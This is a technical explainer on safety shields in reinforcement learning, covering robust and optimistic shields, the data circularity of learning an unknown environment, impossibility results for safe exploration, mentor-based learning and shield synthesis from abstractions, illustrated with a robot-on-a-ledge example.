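# Building and refining safety shields while the environment model is still being learned

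## The circular problem of shielding an unknown environment

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many attempts, or episodes, the agent develops a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that earns as much reward as possible. The Go program AlphaGo made the method famous, and researchers have since applied it to driving, manufacturing, finance and healthcare.

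An agent learns what an action does by taking it, and some actions wreck the robot or hurt a bystander. The usual remedy is a negative reward for harm, but the agent learns from it only after the harm has happened, and sometimes not even then. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into the lava. The agent achieved a reasonable average reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

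A shield restricts or overrides an agent's actions to maintain a stated safety requirement. It can protect the agent starting at the first step of training, but computing it requires a model of the environment, and people often turn to reinforcement learning because they have no such model. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, still describe traditional shielding as reliant on a complete model. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, call the classical approach a fundamental departure from the usual setting, in which the environment is unknown.

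### Models, requirements and horizons

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. These probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone in a side wind. When the drone steers north from a certain cell, it goes north with probability p and drifts into a building with probability 1 − p. The transition graph, which records the possible next states without their probabilities, is enough to show that a crash can happen, but p is needed to determine how often.

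Designers usually write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. Its operator G means "at every step from now on", so "G not-crashed" means that the drone must never crash. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry, and whose inlet valve must keep its setting for three seconds after every switch. These are *safety* requirements in the technical sense because every violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety requirement, because no delay, however long, proves that the drone will never arrive.

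A safety requirement can apply forever or for a limited number of steps, the horizon h. In a random environment, requiring safety forever is often too strict. If every step carries some small unavoidable risk, disaster is certain given enough time, so a shield with no time limit has to forbid nearly everything. Könighofer and colleagues suggest basing h on the application, for example on the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

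### The rule of a probabilistic shield

A shield blocks actions that could lead to a safety violation later. In the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield keeps the inlet from opening once the level is above 93 litres. The tank is still safe at 93 litres, but an opened valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 2 litres may flow in each second and possibly nothing flows out.

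That shield treats the environment as an opponent and blocks any action that could lead to disaster, however improbable. With wind or slippery floors, this can leave the agent with almost no allowed actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a shield that tolerates some risk. It blocks an action if its risk is too large compared with that of the safest action available. Later work often replaces this relative rule with an absolute tolerance θ. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows action a in state s if the best achievable probability of staying safe for h steps, starting with a, is at least 1 − θ.

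The computation runs backwards from the horizon. Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V(s, h) the best achievable probability of staying safe for h steps from s. With no steps left, V is 1 in a safe state; in a bad state it is always 0. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a, h) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′,

and V(s, h) in a safe state is the largest Q(s, a, h) among the available actions. The shield allows a when Q(s, a, h) ≥ 1 − θ. If no action passes, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent choose among those within a small margin of the safest.

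Q is calculated as if the agent will behave as cautiously as possible after the action, which a reward-seeking agent has no reason to do. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain of four steps. At each step the agent can play safe or take a gamble that fails with probability 0.1, and the requirement caps the probability of failure over the whole chain at 0.1. The shield permits the gamble at every step, because playing safe from then on would keep the future risk within the limit. An agent that gambles all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. So θ limits the risk of each decision, but the risk of a whole run can be several times larger.

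A tighter shield would avoid this, but it would be less permissive, meaning that it would allow less of the truly safe behaviour. A shield that only lets a robot stand still may be perfectly safe, but it is useless. When the requirement is absolute and the model is right, a shield can be safe without blocking any safe behaviour. Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this is impossible once the requirement is a probability. Their counterexample has a limit of 0.5 and an environment that sends the agent at random to one of two states, each with a fatal action and a harmless one. A policy that takes the fatal action in just one of the two states respects the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield's decision depends only on the state reached in the current run, so it must either allow the policy that always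 fails or block one that respects the limit.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A shield that acts before the choice gives the agent a list of allowed actions to pick from, and several common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list. A shield that acts after the choice lets a safe action through and replaces an unsafe one, which works with any algorithm and even with a policy that has finished training. But overriding muddles the learning signal, because the reward belongs to the substitute and not to the action the agent proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues considered either crediting the reward to the proposed action or penalizing that action. Either way, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the overriding shield has to stay on after training.

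### A robot and a ledge

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a long, safe path or by a short ledge. It slips off the ledge with probability p, which the designer doesn't know. The true value is 0.02, and the tolerance θ is 0.05. Crossing the ledge takes a single action and the ground beyond it is safe, so the probability of staying safe after choosing the ledge is 1 − p. The rule therefore allows the ledge exactly when p is at most 0.05.

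If p is known to be 0.02, the robot stays safe with probability 0.98. This is above the 0.95 threshold, so the shield allows the ledge. A shield computed from the true model in this way is called an oracle shield, and experimenters use it as a baseline.

Now suppose the designer knows only that p lies between 0 and 0.3. A model that gives a lower and upper bound for each probability is called an interval MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the worst case as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an opponent, called nature, chooses the probabilities within the bounds that are worst for the agent. A robust shield evaluates each action under these worst-case probabilities, while an optimistic shield uses the probabilities within the bounds that are best for the agent.

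| What the designer knows about p | Value used | Probability of staying safe | Ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | open |
| Between 0 and 0.3, robust shield | 0.3 | 0.70 | closed |
| Between 0 and 0.3, optimistic shield | 0 | 1.00 | open |

The robust shield makes a mistake here, since the ledge is within tolerance. The optimistic shield gets it right by luck and would have opened a ledge with p = 0.25 just as readily. As long as the true probability lies inside the interval, a robust shield errs only by blocking too much and an optimistic one only by allowing too much. (Heck and colleagues also write of "optimistic" and "pessimistic" shields, but their model is fully known and the words refer to assumptions about the agent's other choices.)

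A shield that uses the observed frequency of slips instead of an interval can allow crossings of an unsafe ledge. After ten crossings without a slip, that frequency is zero and the shield allows the ledge. But a ledge with p = 0.2 produces ten clean crossings in a row about 11% of the time. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) found in experiments that shields built on such single-number estimates can violate the safety requirement.

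### Why the data cannot simply come first

The robust shield will allow crossings of the ledge once the upper end of the probability interval falls to 0.05. The problem is circular because only data from crossings can lower that bound, and the shield forbids crossings until the bound is low enough. Ten thousand trips along the long path would leave the interval unchanged.

The optimistic shield lets the robot try the ledge, so the robot falls on one crossing in fifty if p is 0.02, and on nearly one in three if p is 0.3, until the evidence leads the shield to block the ledge. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) computed shields from models learned from the agent's own experience. They accept that the agent "needs to experience some safety violations" to learn what matters for safety. That is tolerable in a video game, but Moldovan and Abbeel (2012),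 in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place, and that no method can rule out such accidents without outside knowledge.

Gathering plenty of data before estimating the model, computing the shield and letting the agent learn under its protection leaves the data collection itself unprotected. Brorholt and colleagues reject this approach for real-world use for that reason. In the ledge example, the robust shield allows crossings of a ledge with an observed slip rate of 0.02 only once the margin of error has shrunk to 0.03. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency may stray from the true one, gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2N) after N trials, where δ is the accepted chance of error. At δ = 0.1, reaching 0.03 takes about 1,660 crossings and, on average, 33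 falls, all before the shield exists. Sharper bounds would need fewer crossings, but those crossings would still be unshielded, and nobody could guarantee in advance that the slip rate was 0.02. If it were 0.2, the first hundred crossings alone would cause about twenty falls.

Collecting data first makes sense when someone else has already taken the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues start from data left by earlier runs or produced by a simulator. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes a robust shield from a fixed dataset that an existing policy has generated, and assumes that the designer knows the unsafe states and the transition graph. This is a reasonable starting point for a factory with years of logs. It helps less at the ledge, because a sensible operator will have sent the robot the long way round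 every time, so the logs will contain no crossings.

### Three goals that pull apart

Brorholt and colleagues, whose own answer is to estimate the model, recompute the shield and train the policy in one continuing loop, separate three things a designer wants:

- few safety violations during learning;
- a final policy that meets the safety requirement;
- a high reward.

At the ledge, the robust shield achieves the first two completely but gives up the time that the short route would have saved. The optimistic shield finds the better route but allows some falls along the way. If p were 0.2, it would allow many early falls, yet the final policy could still be safe, since the shield would eventually have enough evidence to block the ledge.

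The first two goals are distinct, because an agent that learns carefully does not necessarily end up careful. In a simulated aircraft-avoidance task, Brorholt and colleagues found that robust shields did not always produce the safer final policy. The agent found an imperfect route early and flew it often, so the estimates for that route were tight and it looked safer than less explored ones. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even where a safer alternative might have existed.

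The conflict between safety and reward depends on the shield's horizon, which is how many steps ahead it looks. In one test environment, the agent picks between two roads, each 100 steps long, and the road with the higher reward carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the agent take the riskier road, which gave a reward of 9.57 and a 40.1% chance that an episode ended in failure. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent took the safe road, with a reward of 5.12 and no failures.

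Allowing some risk can improve both learning and performance. Könighofer and colleagues trained their drone to deliver a package past a group of buildings, in wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. Under a shield with zero risk tolerance, the drone learned to fly around the buildings. With tolerances of 0.03 and 0.05, it could fly between them, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and collected more reward than under the zero-tolerance shield or with no shield.

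Those shields had the true wind probabilities. Another of Brorholt and colleagues' tests, in which an agent collects checkpoints near a gravity well, shows how much reward a designer loses without them. Unshielded, the agent earned a reward of 30.35 and crashed in 99.2% of episodes. The oracle shield, which had the true probabilities, reduced the crash rate to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.86. A robust shield that had to learn the probabilities ended with a similar crash rate, 3.9%, but a reward of 8.27.

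## What must be assumed before the first exploratory action

In general, no algorithm can win back the reward that the robust shield gave up at the gravity well and also avoid causing more crashes. A learner that must never fail cannot try a new action unless its designer assumes something about that action in advance.

### Two worlds with one history

Suppose the robot at the ledge is in one of two possible worlds. In one, the ledge collapses as soon as the robot steps on it. In the other, the ledge is solid rock and a useful shortcut. The worlds are otherwise identical, and so far the robot has only walked the long path.

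1. Until the robot first steps on the ledge, every observation is equally likely in both worlds, because they differ only in what the ledge does.
2. The learner chooses on the basis of its observations and perhaps some random draws. The chance that it first steps on the ledge at, say, step 500 is therefore the same in both worlds.
3. A learner that never fails in the world with the weak ledge must give that step a probability of zero, and likewise every other step.
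4. The probability is then also zero in the solid world, where the robot takes the long path for ever.

The cleverness of the learner plays no part in this, and neither does the amount of data from the long path.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a harsher version. Action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 for ever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. The agent has no long path to fall back on, so it has no action it knows to be safe. Kosoy measures regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy for its environment. Theorists usually want regret to be sublinear, meaning that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. In at least one of these two environments, any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the length of the run. Plaut, Liévano-Karim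 and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

### A small allowance for failure

Suppose the designer accepts some risk and sets a safety budget, the total probability of failure allowed over the whole run. With a budget of 0.05, the robot may step on the weak ledge in at most 5% of runs. Because it cannot tell a weak ledge from a solid one before stepping on it, it also steps on the solid ledge in at most 5% of runs, so in at least 95% of runs it never finds the shortcut.

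Testing is little safer on a ledge that fails only sometimes. Suppose the robot must confirm that the slip rate is at most 0.05. A fall ends the run, so the robot needs 59 clean crossings in a row to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. But if the rate is just above 0.05, the robot will fall during those 59 attempts about 95% of the time, so the permitted probability of a fall during the test would have to be about 0.95. Changing the confidence level does not help, because the robot falls on every dangerous ledge that the test does not wrongly pass.

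The designer can instead average the risk over the possible worlds. If a survey makes the designer 98% sure that the ledge is solid, one step onto it carries a 2% risk under that belief, which fits the budget. If the ledge is in fact weak, the robot still falls every time, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the survey is.

### Keeping a way home

Most exploration theory avoids the two worlds by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. The agent can then recover from every mistake, and an algorithm can simply head for the states it has visited least. Moldovan and Abbeel object that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, even though a crashed helicopter cannot recover on its own.

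They ask instead that the agent keep a way home. The agent follows an outbound policy until a random recall time T, and then a return policy takes over. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

E[probability of reaching home after recall at time T] ≥ δ,

where the expectation E runs over the designer's belief about the environment. Here δ is the required chance of getting home, so 0.99 is a strict setting. If the environment is certainly ergodic, every policy passes at every δ, including one that flies the helicopter into the ground. By assuming ergodicity, a designer removes the safety constraint without noticing.

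Moldovan and Abbeel show why some simpler definitions of safety fail. Requiring only that a way home exist in each possible world is not enough when the agent cannot tell the worlds apart. If the way back is up in one world and left in the other, the agent may fail to return even though a route certainly exists. Computing safety from the average of the possible models can make an action look safer than it is. Suppose a door is equally likely to be always locked or always open. In the averaged model, it opens on half of all attempts, so an agent that keeps pushing is sure to get out. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of staying trapped.

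Lists of safe states and actions also fail. In another of their examples, a safe policy and an unsafe policy take the same action in the same state but differ in what they do afterwards. This is a problem for shields because they judge one action at a time. Macák and colleagues proved a similar difficulty for probabilistic shields.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore compute a lower bound on the chance of getting home. They plan with the average model but subtract a penalty at each step for the uncertainty in its probabilities. For example, if a crossing succeeds with probability 1 in one world and 0.6 in another, and the two are equally likely, the average chance of success is 0.8, but the penalty lowers it to 0.6. The resulting policy is safe under the stated belief, but the method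 also rejects some policies that would have met the safety requirement.

Dropping ergodicity while keeping the usual standards of success leads to a worse outcome. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that, in every computable environment, eventually do as well as anyone could from the position they are then in. This standard is lenient because even an agent in a trap meets it if nothing better is available from there. Even so, such an agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated" with probability 1, meaning in the latter case that it no longer gets recurring opportunities to destroy itself.

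The proof reverses the two-worlds argument. For anything the agent has tried n times, we can imagine a twin world that matches the real one until the next try and then gives the maximum reward for ever. An agent that must do well in the twin has to try again, and the same reasoning applies after every try. If each try destroys the agent with probability at least ε, it survives k tries with probability at most (1 − ε)^k, which falls to zero. The theorem assumes that the real world does not offer near-maximal reward for ever, though Cohen and colleagues note that all existing agents of this type are eventually destroyed even without that condition. The theorem applies to agents that rule out no computable environment in advance, so a designer can avoid its conclusion by ruling some out.

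### Limits at every step and limits on average

The actions a designer has to rule out depend on how strict the safety requirement is. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) studies a limit that must hold at every step. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of breaking the limit, so even a ledge with a slip rate of 0.02 would be forbidden.

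One paper argues, in a remark rather than a numbered theorem, that no safe algorithm can have sublinear regret unless it knows in advance which next states each action can lead to. If the algorithm wrongly lists a disaster among the outcomes of a harmless action, it never tries that action, which may be the best one. If it leaves out a disaster that can happen, it may take the action and cause the disaster. It does not need to know the probability of each next state.

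Their algorithm needs more than this transition graph. It also requires:

- a safe starting policy whose safety values the designer knows;
- transition probabilities and safety values that are linear in known features;
- a set of options that the agent can approach gradually from the safe starting choice;
- rewards and transitions that change smoothly.

Under all of these assumptions, the algorithm stays within the limit at every step of every episode with high probability, and its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Shi and colleagues also prove that any safe algorithm has regret of at least H/(24Δ²), where H is the number of steps in an episode and Δ is the starting policy's safety margin minus an allowance for the spread of possible next states, so halving Δ quadruples this minimum.

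A limit on average cost is easier to keep. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) requires the expected cost of an episode to stay at or below a limit τ, and assumes that the designer knows a policy with expected cost c₀ strictly below τ. The algorithm runs this policy until a pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and τ. It then picks the most promising policy among those whose pessimistic cost estimate stays within the limit. With high probability, the algorithm never violates the limit, and its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

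The gap τ − c₀, or slack, determines how much the robot can explore. Suppose the limit at the ledge is 0.05 falls per trip, the robot never falls on the long path, and the slip rate on the ledge is at most 0.3. The robot can then take the ledge on one trip in six, chosen at random. If the slip rate is 0.3, it falls on one trip in twenty on average, which meets the limit and so counts as zero violations. This is acceptable only if the robot can be recovered after a fall, and Liu and colleagues assume that every episode starts afresh.

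If the designer knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and how far below the safety limit it stays, Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant, however many episodes it runs. The violations come early, while the algorithm is still learning what is safe. Episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it in this total, so a small total doesn't rule out dangerous episodes.

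### Knowledge the designer brings

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) groups earlier work by the assumption it makes to avoid the Heaven or Hell problem. Some researchers assume that the agent can recover from every error. Others give the agent the exact safety constraint, a fallback action that is always safe, or a mentor it can ask. Knowing the exact constraint removes the problem, but few designers know that constraint. A safe policy, a transition graph, a minimum probability and a simulator each provide part of that knowledge.

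Past runs can support the claim that a policy is safe. If n independent runs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting a failure-rate limit of 0.05 therefore takes sixty clean runs, and a limit of 0.01 takes about three hundred. The slack is the gap between this upper bound and the limit, so a designer who uses the observed rate of zero instead of the bound will overstate the slack. The runs also have to come from the conditions in which the agent will explore, because safe runs on a dry floor don't show that the policy is safe on a wet one.

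A transition graph lets a designer exclude every action that can lead to harm. Engineers can draw it up from a hazard analysis and compare it with the logs. Any logged transition missing from the graph refutes it, but engineers cannot prove the graph complete from logs, however many they collect. Because the graph contains no probabilities, a designer cannot use it to justify letting the agent onto the ledge.

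If the designer assumes a minimum transition probability, the agent can infer the graph from data. When every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.1, the chance of missing a given outcome in 44 trials is below 1%. With a minimum of 0.01, the agent needs 459 trials. The assumption does not protect the first trial, because the agent has no data yet. Data also cannot confirm the minimum, because the outcomes that would refute it are too rare to appear. If the designer assumes a minimum of 0.05 but the ledge has a slip rate of 0.02, the robot has a 30% chance of crossing 59 times without a slip, and the designer would then conclude that slipping is impossible. The designer therefore has to justify the minimum from physics or from the design of the system, such as a specified error rate for a component.

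A simulator lets the agent make mistakes without causing harm. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) compares seven learning methods for problems with limits on expected cost. Four of them need a simulator that can supply rewards and constraint values for any state and action. The method the paper analyses needs no simulator and, with high probability, keeps within the limits throughout learning. It adds the logarithm of each safety margin to the quantity that the agent maximizes. The logarithm falls without bound as a margin approaches zero, which steers the agent away from the limit as long as its learning steps are small enough.

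Instead of a simulator, this method requires a known safe policy with some margin to start from. It also needs more data. Halving the error in the final policy takes about 64 times as many samples, compared with 16 times for a simulator-free method that keeps only the average violation at zero.

A simulator can distinguish between the two worlds only if it reproduces the real one. The natural check is to compare its predictions with real data near the hazard, but real data are scarcest there. Even if the simulator predicts the long path perfectly, its model of the ledge may still be a guess.

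### Learning from neighbours

An agent can learn about an action before taking it if it assumes that risk changes smoothly between similar actions. Suppose a ledge 30 cm wide has a slip rate of 0.01, and the rate rises by at most 0.01 for each centimetre of width lost. A ledge 26 cm wide then has a slip rate of at most 0.05, although nobody has crossed it. Gaussian-process methods for safe exploration rely on the same idea.

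Liaw and Plaut show what an agent can achieve by assuming smooth rewards when it has no one to ask for help. At each step, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The designer knows that committing is worthwhile at one familiar input, and that the reward for committing changes at a limited rate as inputs move away from it. If the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret by committing only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and only where the evidence does not already show harm.

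If every input is very far from the familiar one, no algorithm can succeed. Liaw and Plaut prove this with two reward functions. In the first, committing always gives a reward of 1, and in the second, committing that far from the familiar input is disastrous. Abstaining doesn't reveal which function is real, so an agent must either risk disaster by committing or never commit and possibly lose a reward of 1 at every step. Smoothness therefore helps with inputs close to those the agent already knows, and exploration has to spread outwards from there.

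Existing data can show that a proposed limit on the rate of change is too low, but not that it is high enough. A designer should therefore look for thresholds, such as the point where a tyre loses grip or the load at which a part breaks. Plaut and colleagues (2025) discuss two X-ray spots, one of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm, which normally carry similar risks. They argue that if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a better encoding would not treat the two spots as similar. This preserves the assumed limit in theory, but the designer must already know where the jump is to build that encoding.

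### Recovery

If the agent can recover from every failure, ordinary exploration is acceptable and the only concern is how much time and effort it takes. Recovery often depends on people. In *When to Ask for Help* by Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), the typical failure is a robot arm pushing an object off a table and being unable to retrieve it. Their agent learns to recognize and avoid such states, and asks for help when it enters one. In simulated control tasks, it needed fewer interventions than existing methods. The approach works because someone can pick the object up, so it would not suit an agent whose first mistake injures a person.

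To check recoverability, a team can list the failure states, recover from each one, and record the time and cost. It should also read the definition of regret behind any guarantee it relies on. Plaut and colleagues note that some definitions compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position. An agent that has fallen into Hell, where every action is equally bad, then counts as a success because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for such definitions eventually enter every trap they encounter.

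### Someone to ask

An advisor can show the agent what an action does, or that it is best avoided, so the agent doesn't have to find out alone. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and that, in every state, it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability above some ε. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which must be true. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might have taken the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. Otherwise, it lets the advisor choose. Since the advisor never enters traps, any action it might take is safe.

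Kosoy proves that regret grows at most as the ¾ power of the planning horizon and the number of delegations at most as the ¼ power, so a horizon 16 times as long needs about twice as many delegations. The regret bound also grows roughly as the 1.5 power of the number of hypotheses, so adding hypotheses as a precaution loosens the bound.

In most real settings the agent never sees exactly the same state twice, so it must also judge when the mentor's earlier advice applies. Assuming a mentor and smoothness is not enough for this. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that if the agent's rate of questions falls to zero, in the worst case it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct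 action. Advice about one section doesn't help the agent in the next, and the agent never asks about most sections, so the small risks of guessing add up.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless. It follows its current estimate of the mentor's policy in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the result to MDPs with irreversible transitions and no resets. Both the regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions in one dimension and about 530,000 in ten. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how far each new state is from those it has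 asked about. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

The choice of mentor limits what the agent can learn. The 2025 guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so a robot whose mentor always takes the long path will learn to take it too. Such a mentor also fails Kosoy's second condition if the ledge is the better route. A mentor who uses the ledge must already know that it is safe.

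Acting safely is also a different skill from recognizing danger. Cohen and colleagues suggest that human mentors may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognize them as dangerous if an agent proposed them. A team that plans to have people approve or veto an agent's actions should therefore test those people on proposed actions, including some known to be harmful, rather than rely on their record of safe operation.

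### An audit of the assumptions

Before the agent takes its first exploratory action, a reviewer can use the table below to check the assumptions behind the claimed guarantee. Each assumption needs evidence from its row.

| Assumption | What it allows | How to check it | When to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy with slack | Exploration within a limit on average cost, with a fallback | Count clean runs in current conditions and compare the upper bound on failures with the limit | The bound leaves no gap below the limit, or conditions have changed |
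| Known transition graph | Exclusion of every action that can lead to harm | Carry out a hazard analysis and search the logs for transitions the graph lacks | The logs contain even one such transition |
| Minimum transition probability | Inference of the possible outcomes from a finite number of trials | Ask for an argument from physics or design | The only support is that rare outcomes have not appeared in the data |
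| Smoothness | Judgement of an untried action from similar ones | Find the steepest change in existing data and ask experts about thresholds | A threshold may lie between the tried and untried actions |
| Recoverability | Ordinary trial and error | Carry out the recovery from each failure state and record its cost | A failure can injure someone, or the guarantee counts a trapped agent as a success |
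| Simulator | Dangerous trials without real harm | Compare predictions with real data near the hazard | No real data exist near the hazard |
| Mentor | Knowledge of dangerous actions without trying them | Test the mentor on harmful proposals and estimate the number of questions | The mentor never uses the action in question, or cannot answer in time |

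## Building the first shield from partial knowledge

A designer almost always knows something about an environment before the agent starts acting in it. This knowledge may be a rough physical description, a list of possible outcomes, a set of old logs or a few rival models. Any of these can produce a working shield immediately if the model's errors overstate the danger rather than understate it.

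A model over-approximates an environment when it includes everything the environment can do. If an action avoids disaster whatever happens in such a model, it also avoids disaster in reality, because the shield has already checked everything that could really happen. Dangers that exist only in the model may restrict the agent unnecessarily, but they don't make it less safe. Violations can occur if the model omits a real danger or if the designer gives something the wrong safety label, such as marking a pit as solid ground.

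### A coarse model of the danger

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shields from an abstraction, a small model that includes only what matters for safety. In their water tank example, the learner has to find out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the shield's model can leave out energy. The model contains the water level, the valve, an inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and an outflow of 0 to 1 litre per second.

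The abstraction is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the sequence of actions and observations. It must accept every sequence the real environment can produce. The real environment may have infinitely many states, and the designer does not need to know its probabilities.

An algorithm builds the shield by solving a game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent picks an action. The algorithm finds the winning region, which contains every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent in this region. For the tank, the game has 602 states and synthesis takes less than a second.

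The tank also shows how over-approximation can make a shield block safe actions. The 93-litre limit on opening the valve allows for the worst case, in which 6 litres flow in and none flow out. Suppose that at least half a litre per second always leaves the tank, but the designer doesn't know this. The level can then rise by only 4.5 litres, so opening the valve at 94 or 95 litres would be safe, but the shield still blocks it. Suppose instead that the pump can deliver 3 litres per second. The shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres, which can add 9 litres and make the tank overflow.

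The shield can allow the actions it blocks only if it has a better abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every action their shield blocks, there is an environment that fits the abstraction and all the observations so far in which the action creates a risk that no later choice can remove.

This construction fails badly when the abstraction is wrong. The agent only has to stay safe in environments that match the abstraction, so it wins the safety game as soon as the environment does something the abstraction rules out. From then on, the shield allows every action. For example, a jump of 3 litres in one second would prove the tank model wrong, and the shield would stop interfering. A designer should treat such an observation as an alarm and hand control to a backup policy, a trusted controller that takes over when the learner's action cannot be shown to be safe.

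A shield can work even when its abstraction leaves out a great deal. In a simulated driving task, the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the run.

Leaving out detail causes another problem when the safety requirement is a probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their robust shield stays safe when they compute it on a finite abstraction of an infinite environment. To prove that it also blocks almost nothing unnecessarily, they need the stronger condition that each history of abstract states corresponds to a single real history. For example, a robot might be safe because it uses a ledge only on dry days. If the abstraction doesn't record the weather, the shield cannot certify that policy.

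### When the agent cannot see the state

The water-tank shield always has the current water level. Many sensors give only an observation that fits several states, such as a camera image that looks the same in two corridors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) handles this with a belief support, the set of all states the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations.

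After each action, the shield updates the set of states the agent might be in by replacing each state with all its possible successors, then discarding those that don't fit the new observation. This requires the transition graph but no probabilities. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe from every set that might result, so uncertainty about the state blocks actions. In the Evade task, the agent flees from a faster robot and can see only its surroundings, but it can use a turn to scan the whole grid, which shrinks the set.

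Extra transitions in the model are harmless if the requirement is only to avoid bad states. (The paper's sentence introducing this theorem has the condition backwards, but the formal definition is right.) They can be harmful if the agent must also reach a goal, because the shield then has to keep the agent out of dead ends, and a transition that doesn't exist may look like a way out of one. For example, if the model includes an exit from a pit that has none, the shield lets the agent walk in. For requirements of this kind, Carr and colleagues need the exact graph.

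They tested their shields on six grid tasks. With a standard learning algorithm and 5,000 episodes, the unshielded agent broke the safety requirement 3,153 times during learning and 1,023 times afterwards, averaged over the tasks. The shielded agent never broke it. When they removed the shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the counts were 1,867 and 502. When they faded it out, applying it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0, the counts were 27 and 5. The agent had learned most of the shield's restrictions by the time the shield was gone, but 5 violations after learning would still be too many where a failure can kill someone.

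The shield also affected how quickly the agent learned. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one, so it found the reward far more often. The effect was small in Evade, where the blocked moves rarely led to a collision and the agent usually had an equally good alternative. Giving the agent the belief support without the shield sped up learning somewhat but did not make it safe, because the belief support describes where the agent may be, not where its next action may lead.

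Computing one shield for a large problem takes a lot of computation. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the safety requirement into parts. The agent stayed safe in environments about 100 times larger than other leading model-based methods could handle.

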